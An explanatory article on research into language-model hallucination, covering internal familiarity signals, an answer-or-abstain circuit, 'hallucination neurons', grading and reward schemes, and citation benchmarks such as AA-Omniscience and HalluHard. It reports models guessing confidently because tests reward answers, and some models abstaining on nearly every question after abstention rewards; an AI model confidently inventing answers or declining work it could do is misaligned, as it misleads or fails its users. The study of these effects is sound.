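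Adding the "unknown" direction to the activity of the smallest Gemma 2 model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. The addition was about twice the size of the activity itself, so this test shows only that the direction can make the model decline. A gentler test gives better evidence of what the direction normally does. When the researchers changed the model so that it could no longer write anything in that direction, it declined far less often. They had found both directions using the pretrained model, before it became a chatbot, so post-training probably connected an existing signal to declining.

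A model's internal activity can distinguish famous people from invented ones without causing the model to decline questions about the invented ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Polish-language models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous and invented athletes. Even in the smallest model, a simple classifier reading the internal activity could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. Yet the models wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes and declined only twice in the whole study, both times in the largest model. In Gemma-4-12B, which does decline, the connection between internal activity and declining is strong. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing its activity along one direction made it decline every question about well-known names, and pushing the opposite way made it answer every question about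 unknown and invented ones.

Familiarity explains only some hallucinations. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models with questions about made-up subjects and found that they tended to invent an answer when the relation between subject and answer was close to linear. In a linear relation, roughly the same simple calculation leads from any subject to its answer. One model said the nonexistent star "Bolo-03459" was in Scorpius.

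Fame can even reduce hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models by having them choose between scientists who might fit a description. In one GPT setting, the hallucination rate was 8.2 percent when the wrong candidate was the more famous one and 13.5 percent when it wasn't. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as between a scientist and an award, which can outweigh a detail that rules that scientist out. This doesn't contradict the work on familiar names, which is about whether a model answers at all rather than which answer it picks.

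### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why a model answers when its own activity contains a sign that it shouldn't. They used ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no definite answer, those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue need several documents, one of which is missing.

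Nguyen and colleagues first collected tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence". They then read the model's scores before it had written anything and calculated a margin:

Δ = (highest score of any other token) − (highest score of an abstaining token)

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Δ was 3.25 for Qwen 3.5 4B. At temperature 1, this makes the best answering token about 26 times as likely as the best abstaining token (e^3.25 ≈ 26).

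The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to do in 97.6 percent of cases. The margin also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. Even so, the margin was positive on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 percent in Gemma 3 4B.

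The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks. To find the ones that matter, the researchers gave each of these components a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and left the rest of the model unchanged:

1. Adjust the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Continue from there with added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stay closed form the "abstention-promoting" group.
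3. Return to the result of step 1 and add pressure to close every gate instead. Components whose gates stay open form the "commitment-promoting" group.

The researchers call the two groups together the commit-abstain circuit. It made up 2.0 to 11.8 percent of a model's components, with a median of 5.2 percent. The gates of all the other components follow the pressure.

Through the first 80 percent of the layers, the margin moved towards answering even on questions where the model eventually abstained, and on those questions it then dropped sharply. Where the model wrongly answered, the margin kept rising until about 90 percent of the way through, and the late drop was too small to reverse the rise.

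The results of amplifying the components fit this account. Moderate amplification of the abstention group cut wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but it also raised wrongful abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Amplifying the commitment group had the opposite effect. At extreme strengths, amplifying the commitment group nearly eliminated wrongful abstention, but amplifying the abstention group did not eliminate wrong answers, even when the researchers multiplied its output by 1,000.

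When Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment group, models abstained less often, although they should have abstained more. Of their decisions, 31.7 percent switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4 percent switched the other way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the group also helps the model tell answerable and unanswerable questions apart. That is plausible, because removing it shrank the separation between the two kinds of question much more than removing random components did. But it means that the group does more than push towards an answer, so a simple contest between early commitment and late abstention is only part of what happens.

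The researchers also trained a small network to use the circuit's activity to decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4 percent of the time, 12.2 points more than the sign of the margin alone. The same kind of network given randomly chosen components did no better than the margin, so the choice of components mattered. However, HaMI, an existing detector that uses a broader range of a model's activity, averaged about 79 percent. The network also improved decisions on two datasets it had not been trained on, and the method worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

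Most of the 12.2-point gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. If half of the test questions were unanswerable, which would match the original error rates and accuracy, the new accuracy implies that wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell only from about 30 to 25 percent.

The study covers only questions that nobody could answer from the information given. A question about a stranger's birthday is different, because it has a correct answer that the model hasn't learned. The same components may be involved in that case, but the experiments didn't test this.

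### Are there hallucination neurons?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that less than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it is hallucinating. They tested six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to predict hallucination from as few neurons as possible.

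On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 percent for the same number of random neurons. Their accuracy on questions about invented things ranged from 97 percent in Llama 3.3 70B to 43 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

Amplifying these neurons generally made models more compliant. They more often accepted false premises, such as that cats have feathers, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that making up an answer is one form of it. The neurons also predicted errors in the pretrained versions of the models, and post-training had changed them less than most other neurons. These findings suggest that the neurons originate in pretraining.

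*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on two 4-billion-parameter Gemma models with three sets of questions. The neurons again predicted errors, very well on biomedical questions but only modestly on questions from web searches. However, these particular neurons may not be special. In one of the models, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had not selected. If several neurons carry nearly the same information, a classifier that must use few of them picks one more or less arbitrarily. Slightly different training data led to a different selection, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

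Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, though it might have been expected to improve the answers. Switching off random neurons gave 48.2 percent. Cavus and colleagues see the difference as confirmation that the neurons affect behaviour, and say their results "refine rather than refute" the original claim. An effect this small is weak support for calling them hallucination neurons. The scoring also counted refusals as wrong, so accuracy could have fallen because the model declined more often, which would fit the idea that the neurons promote compliance.

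*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in six subject areas. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, classifiers scored 0.783 in the area they were trained on and 0.563 in others. The gap appeared in all five models. But the six areas included moral judgements, the tone of financial news and faults in computer code, where a wrong answer is a misclassification rather than an invented fact. Classifiers transferred better across the three sets of factual questions that Cavus and colleagues used, with scores from 0.63 to 0.87.

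Gao and colleagues' question filter removes random slips but, like the difficulty check for Humanity's Last Exam, lets through questions with a wrong answer key. Some "hallucinations" in the training data may therefore be correct answers. Such cases are probably a minority, because the classifiers still predict errors far better than chance.

The evidence supports the claim that a model's activity contains information about whether its answer is wrong, and that some of this information can be read from a few neurons. But it doesn't support the idea that hallucination is located in those neurons, or that switching them off would cure it. Gao and colleagues themselves say that simply suppressing the neurons isn't enough.

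### Does hallucination enter at generation time?

A model's tendency to hallucinate comes from training, although each false sentence appears only when the model generates it. Before the first token of an answer, the model's parameters and the prompt have already fixed the score of every possible first token, and chance affects only which one the program picks. In the commit-abstain study, the scores at that point almost always showed whether the model would go on to answer. The signals for familiar names and the supposed hallucination neurons were also present in pretrained models, which fits the statistical argument that pretraining leads to errors.

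How much the generation process contributes to an error depends on the kind of error. When GPT-4 invented factors of 9677, it could identify the mistake in a separate conversation, and writing out the steps first prevented most errors of this kind without any retraining. If the model never learned a person's birthday, changing the order of steps or the temperature won't produce the right date except by luck. The model can only abstain or look the date up.

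Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't inspect the leading commercial models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception, but Anthropic studied it in-house, one prompt at a time. Larger models in the same family were generally better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and amplifying the neurons that Gao and colleagues identified changed the behaviour of larger models less. The general mechanisms may well carry over to the leading models, but figures such as the 27 percent of unanswerable questions probably don't.

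## Why do later training and testing leave the guessing in place?

Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", and some current models often do. But most tests and many reinforcement learning rewards score that answer the same as a wrong one, so making a model more cautious usually lowers its scores.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Under ordinary grading, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. On 1,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that guessed every date would score about 3 points and make about 997 false statements, while a model that declined to answer any of them would score 0.

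Kalai and colleagues proved that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Every question has at least one answer that the grader would accept, and the number of plausible answers is finite, so at least one of them must have a nonzero probability of being accepted. They also reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, a "fair" reply containing factual errors can score 5 or 6 out of 10, while "I don't know" may get only 3 or 4.

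They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini, although it made almost four times as many mistakes. The order changed when the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit and told the models to guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then answered nearly everything and got 21.8 percent right, compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini. It had scored lower before because it declined to guess, not because it knew less. The questions it had declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong. Answering another 62 percent of the questions raised its accuracy by only about 6 points, so roughly nine in ten of those extra answers were wrong.

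### Penalties and thresholds

An old remedy, familiar from school exams, is to subtract L points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L)

For a model that is 60 percent sure of its answer, the best choice depends on the penalty:

| Penalty L | Threshold for answering | Average score if it answers | Better choice |
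|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving L / (1 + L) points for abstaining. With L = 3, "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, more than the 0.6 the model can expect from answering.

The calculation assumes that the model is calibrated. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time when it is "60 percent sure", it will still answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, and it will lose an average of 0.2 points on each such question.

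No single penalty suits every use, because inventing the load limit of a lift is more serious than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which each question includes the scoring rules for mistakes and abstentions. The same model can then take a test at several penalties. A good model should guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain rather than guess when the penalty is high.

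### Four models with and without stated scoring

Kalai and colleagues applied a safeguard to four leading models on SimpleQA to see which kind of grading would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise.

The table shows each result before and after the safeguard. The maximum score is 1, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

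| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Wrong answers, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Score with L = 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

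When the question did not state how answers would be scored, the safeguard removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but accuracy fell for all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Every score rose when the question stated the scoring.

The safeguard worked differently where accuracy rose. The question said that mistakes carried no penalty, so abstaining was pointless and the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Abstaining can't raise accuracy, but the result shows that a developer can use the safeguard without losing accuracy if the test makes clear when to guess.

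With a penalty of 1, withholding answers also raised all four scores when the question did not mention the penalty. Grok 4's score, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.21. So the penalty makes this safeguard worthwhile even if it is not stated. Stating the penalty has a separate benefit, because models can then adjust by themselves. Telling Grok 4 about the penalty raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22 without any safeguard.

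The adjustment was far from complete. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though they had been told the penalty. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that doesn't state its scoring rule is closer to everyday use. A model might learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions penalties. Their scoring also leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess", which are often more useful than a flat claim or a refusal.

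A company that builds a product on a model can tell the model, on its users' behalf, how much a wrong answer matters. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt that offers 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 70 percent confident. The prompt also asks for the model's confidence and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they made the model guess to find out whether it had withheld a correct answer.

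They tried this with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts:

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 81% |

The simple instruction made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. With the same instruction, a small Llama model answered only 0.2 percent of the questions. The full prompt avoided this, and its most influential part was the stated reward for abstaining. For GPT-5 mini, however, a simpler method did slightly better. When the researchers kept the same number of answers but chose those with the highest stated confidence, 32 percent were wrong.

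### What a hallucination rate measures

A few tests now penalise mistakes. One of the best known is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis runs without giving models any search tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which an AI agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software. Models are prompted to answer only if they are confident and told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Another model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct.

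With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a unattempted questions, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50 percent. A model that declines every question gets 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first results. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one.

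The two can look very different for the same model. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 in first place, with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 12 percent of the questions (79 − 67). It failed to give a correct answer to 21 percent, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57 percent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 percent.

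Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4 percent, the lowest on the list. It answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, but it nearly always declines when it can't answer. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, puts it among the models with at least 45 percent accuracy. Its accuracy can't be above about 66 percent, because its net score is no higher than 64, the third-best on the list. So it answered roughly 1.4 to 2.3 percent of all questions wrongly, compared with 12 percent for Fable 5.2.

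Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.2 is better, as the net scores show. Carbon becomes better once a wrong answer does somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy.

A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, comes third with a rate of 8 percent. In the first results, larger models were more accurate but did not have lower hallucination rates, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

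Press reports often treat the rate as a share of all answers. Voss writes that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which is at least about twice the real share. Voss's article appears to make the same mistake with a Grok model, which it says hallucinated on "roughly 22%" of complex questions. For Fable 5.2, this misreading would turn a real share of 12 percent into 57 percent. Martindale's (2026) headline in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", which is true of the published rate, but readers can't learn from it what the rate leaves out. The Decoder explained in 2025 that a high rate is a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance.

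At the time, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53 percent, but its hallucination rate was 88 percent, so it answered about 41 percent of the questions incorrectly. Its net score of 13 was still the best of any model. The rise from 13 to 67 in a year probably understates the improvement, because the current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, and removing them lowered most models' scores.

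The hallucination rate becomes harder to interpret as models improve. If 3 percent of the answer key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would have a net score of 94 but a hallucination rate of 100 percent, because the grader would mark all its answers to the questions with wrong keys as incorrect. Carbon has so few answers marked wrong that such errors are probably uncommon in this test, at least among the questions it answers.

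The rate can rise even when a model gives more correct answers. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1 percent of the questions, all of which it now declines, it would make the same number of mistakes. But the denominator would shrink, so its rate would rise from 57 to 60 percent.

This affects a major ranking, Artificial Analysis' main index. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10 percent and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent. In the example above, the extra correct answers would add 0.10 points to the index through accuracy but subtract 0.14 through the hallucination rate. The index therefore rewards abstention, but somewhat inconsistently. Most of its other tests reward only success, so an honest "I can't do this" gets no credit on them.

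### Training on facts that the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, can also cause hallucinations, even if every example is correct. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that a model hallucinated more when a larger share of the facts in its fine-tuning data was new to it, according to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduced the effect.

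One explanation, similar to the argument about grading, is that the model may learn to answer whether or not it knows, because each unfamiliar example trains it to give a confident answer to a question it could not have answered before. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against others in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

The researchers first asked a model each question with several prompts. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on these test facts peaked at 93 percent while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the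 unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If the model had learned to answer everything, both kinds of name should have done similar damage. The researchers conclude that the main cause is interference, in which learning about one thing disturbs what the model has stored about similar things.

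Their experiments define hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model used to answer correctly. They therefore explain how a model loses facts, but they don't rule out that fine-tuning also makes it more likely to guess about things it never knew. Another 2024 study, by Kang and colleagues, suggests that it may. It found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

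Interference is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after it had learned the question format, then penalised the model during further training if its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. This reduced the drop in performance on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Updating only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned hardly any new ones.

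The drop was smaller with more realistic training data. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, the model finished 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it had started.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards repeats the scoring of ordinary tests. *TIAR* (2026) argues that this trains a model to be a good test taker, which encourages guessing. The arithmetic of GRPO, the method that compares responses within a group, shows how. Suppose that a model answers a question eight times and is right once, wrong five times and abstains twice:

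| Response | Advantage if abstaining and wrong answers both earn 0 | Advantage if wrong answers earn −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| "I don't know" | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.4 | −0.7 |

With the usual reward, training makes the one correct answer more likely, even if it was a lucky guess, and discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. If wrong answers are penalised, training favours abstaining over a wrong answer.

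In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with an extra option for "I don't know". They gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, and they varied r. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

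| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, before training | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B, r = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite 3.3 2B, before training | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite 3.3 2B, r = 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite 3.3 2B, r = 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Training greatly reduced the number of wrong answers Qwen gave, but it reduced the number of right answers by about as much. With a penalty of 1 for each mistake and none for abstaining, Qwen's score would hardly change, going from 38.1 to 37.7. With a penalty of 3, it would rise from −16.5 to 17.1. The training therefore helps only if mistakes are heavily penalized. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

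Granite's collapse was a sensible response to the reward. At r = 0.3, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 65 percent confidence, and Granite was right less than half the time. If its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, declining every question was the best policy. At r = −0.5, neither model abstained at all, because the threshold was 25 percent, which a random choice among four answers already reaches.

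Rewards can't reinforce a response that a model never gives. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03 percent of the time before training, and the rate was zero after training that rewarded abstention. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on answers, 30 percent of which they had replaced at random with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model was right on 35 percent of the problems, wrong on 26 percent and abstained on 39 percent. The version that never abstained was right on 66 percent and wrong on 34 percent, so the abstaining version's share of correct answers was 31 percentage points lower, while its share of wrong answers was only 8 points lower.

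Too much abstention early in training causes the opposite problem. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" on questions where none of a model's attempts are correct. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, abstaining gets an advantage of 1.7, however small the reward for abstaining, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If many early groups look like this, the model may stop attempting questions it could have learned to answer.

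Several methods try to adjust the reward to what the model knows. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information. It estimates the model's chance of success on each question and sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 minus that chance. If the model succeeds 80 percent of the time, answering earns 0.8 on average and abstaining earns 0.2. At 30 percent, answering earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns 0.7. It also adjusts the reward if the model abstains too often or too rarely.

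A fixed reward also trains the model to use one confidence threshold, although a doctor and a quiz player need different ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), one earlier method, TruthRL, always uses a penalty of 1, and another, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. A single model that follows a stated threshold would be more practical and would suit the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose.

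### Is grading the cause?

Kalai and colleagues argue that grading explains why the guessing persists. It can't explain why the guessing starts, because that happens in pretraining. Much of the evidence fits their explanation. Their simple safeguard cut wrong answers by a third to two thirds but lowered accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason not to use it. Models also guess less when a prompt states a penalty for wrong answers, so some of their guessing is a matter of policy rather than ignorance.

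The models scored poorly at penalties of 3 and 9 because they answered too often, even though they were told the penalty for mistakes. Comparing two of a model's own answers improved the score for every model at those penalties too, so the models had some information about which answers were doubtful and did not make full use of it. This is what we would expect if training had rewarded them for answering even when in doubt.

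New scoring rules would not remove the other causes. The mistakes about Milan came from interference between similar names, not from a reward for guessing. A small model like Granite may be unable to separate what it knows from what it doesn't, and then a penalty makes it decline every question. Human raters' preference for confident replies could also keep models sounding sure even if every public test penalised mistakes.

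The wide gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 also suggests that leaderboards influence what developers do but don't determine it. Both companies compete on the same tests, yet one model nearly always declines when it can't answer and the other answers wrongly more than half the time.

Nobody has tested the central claim directly. The experiment with four models showed which scoring rules would favour a safeguard, but it did not involve training any model or studying how companies choose between versions. Most of the researchers have worked at OpenAI and seen such choices firsthand, but blaming shared tests also takes some of the blame off individual developers. A better test would develop two assistants from the same pretrained model, selecting one for accuracy and the other for a score that penalises mistakes. If grading is the main cause, the second assistant should guess much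 less in ordinary conversations, where nobody mentions a penalty.

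## Does giving a model sources stop it from making things up?

A model that never learned a fact can guess, decline to answer or look it up. Looking things up, known as retrieval, greatly reduces hallucination on some questions but hardly at all on others. In one demanding test, the best system made unsupported claims about 60 percent of the time from memory and 30 percent with web search.

### From a question to a cited answer

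Suppose someone in Cardiff asks a chatbot whether they have to pay for a prescription. A chatbot with retrieval typically goes through four steps:

1. The model turns the question into a search query, such as "prescription charges Wales".
2. A search engine finds matching pages, and a program picks out the most relevant passages.
3. The program places those passages in the model's input, next to the question.
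4. The model writes an answer with citations, one token at a time as usual.

Many systems do the matching in step 2 with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. If q is the list for the query and d the list for a passage, the program computes

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

and keeps the passages with the highest values. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. This measures whether a passage is on the right topic, not whether it is correct. A page about charges in England would score well for the question from Cardiff, and so would a page from 2006, when Wales still charged.

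Each step can go wrong:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The search finds nothing relevant | The query is "do I have to pay", and the results are about parking fines |
| The search finds the wrong source | The page describes the rules in England |
| The model misreads the right source | The Welsh page offers free prescriptions mainly to patients of Welsh doctors, but the answer promises them to everyone |
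| The model adds a claim from memory | The answer includes the English charge, which has gone up since the model's training |
| The citation does not support its sentence | The link after the English charge leads to the Welsh page, which doesn't mention it |

Developers can restrict citations to the documents that the search returned, so the model can't invent a reference. But the model still selects which document to attach to which sentence by predicting tokens.

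Small failure rates add up. If a system finds the right page 90 percent of the time, reads it correctly 95 percent of the time and adds nothing false 95 percent of the time, all three go well in only about 81 percent of cases (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95).

Some tests measure only how well a model reads a source. The search company Vectara runs a leaderboard on which each model gets the document it needs, so any error is a misreading or an addition. Vectara replaced its original documents with harder ones after the top models' scores bunched together. *HalluHard* objects that such tests partly measure whether a model obeys the instruction to use only the document.

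### How HalluHard checks citations

*HalluHard*, published in February 2026, tests the whole process. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a court can admit the testimony of a witness in a mechanic's assault trial, whom the mechanic had told the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, so that the models could have seen them in training. Half of the papers have more than 1,000 citations, and the rest have between 5 and 30.

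A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, which makes three rounds per conversation. In the three fields other than programming, every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. The judge, a set of programs built around GPT-5-mini, then checks the answers:

1. It extracts the claims that have a citation and samples five from each answer.
2. It searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and downloads full texts, including PDFs.
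3. It selects the passages closest to the claim, about 1,500 words at most.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

The paper's claim that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" is wrong. The cited paper is real, but it requires the test's questions to have answers that do not change over time.

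A claim fails if it is only partly supported or if its reference has a wrong detail, such as the year. Admitting uncertainty does not count as a hallucination. For programming, the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if even one installation command, package or function doesn't exist.

To test the judge, two postgraduates spent around ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. They agreed with each other on 93.5 percent of the references and on 92.5 percent of the decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The judge matched their joint verdict on 97.0 percent of references and 87.9 percent of support decisions, compared with 94.0 and 81.8 percent for SAFE, an older method that uses only search-result snippets. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, the judge matched a person's verdict on 94 percent of references and 86 percent of support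 decisions.

Most disagreements were about how strict to be. In one case, the judge rejected a reference because the article ended on page 645 rather than 644, but the people accepted it. In another, the judge accepted a claim about a trademark ruling, but a person found the claim broader than the ruling. Since the judge errs in both directions, some of its mistakes cancel out in an average. The paper includes no comparable check of the programming results.

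### What search changed

The researchers tested 17 configurations of models, but only two of them had web search. Google's Gemini models returned links that the judge couldn't open, and the open-weight models had no built-in search. The table gives the share of claims that failed, or for programming the share of answers:

| Field | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
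|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. HalluHard's website, the *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, puts both systems at about 30 percent with search, which understates the rate for GPT-5.2.

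A rate of 30 percent is high for anyone who relies on the answers. The ten answers that people checked by hand contained about 12 claims each, and an answer of that length would have three or four failed claims on average.

The 30 percent failure rate comes from deliberately hard questions and a judge that checks whether claims are supported, not whether they are true, so it doesn't mean that 30 percent of what these systems tell people is false. A correctly stated legal rule fails if the model cites the wrong page. This matters most for the results without search, where the models had to recall page numbers and publication details from memory. Few people would use a chatbot that way, so the drop from 60 to 30 percent probably overstates how many false statements search prevents.

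Answers also get worse as the conversations go on, except in programming, where the questions tend to become narrower. As with GPT-4's invented factors of 9677, one mistake can lead to others. On research questions without search, 34 of the 166 incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first answers (about 20 percent) appeared again later in the conversation. For the six other configurations checked, the share was between 4 and 13 percent.

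### Invented references and unsupported claims

For the research questions, *HalluHard* reports how many references failed. Subtracting that figure from the total leaves the claims whose reference was real but did not support them:

| System | Reference failed | Real reference, claim unsupported | Claim passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
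| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
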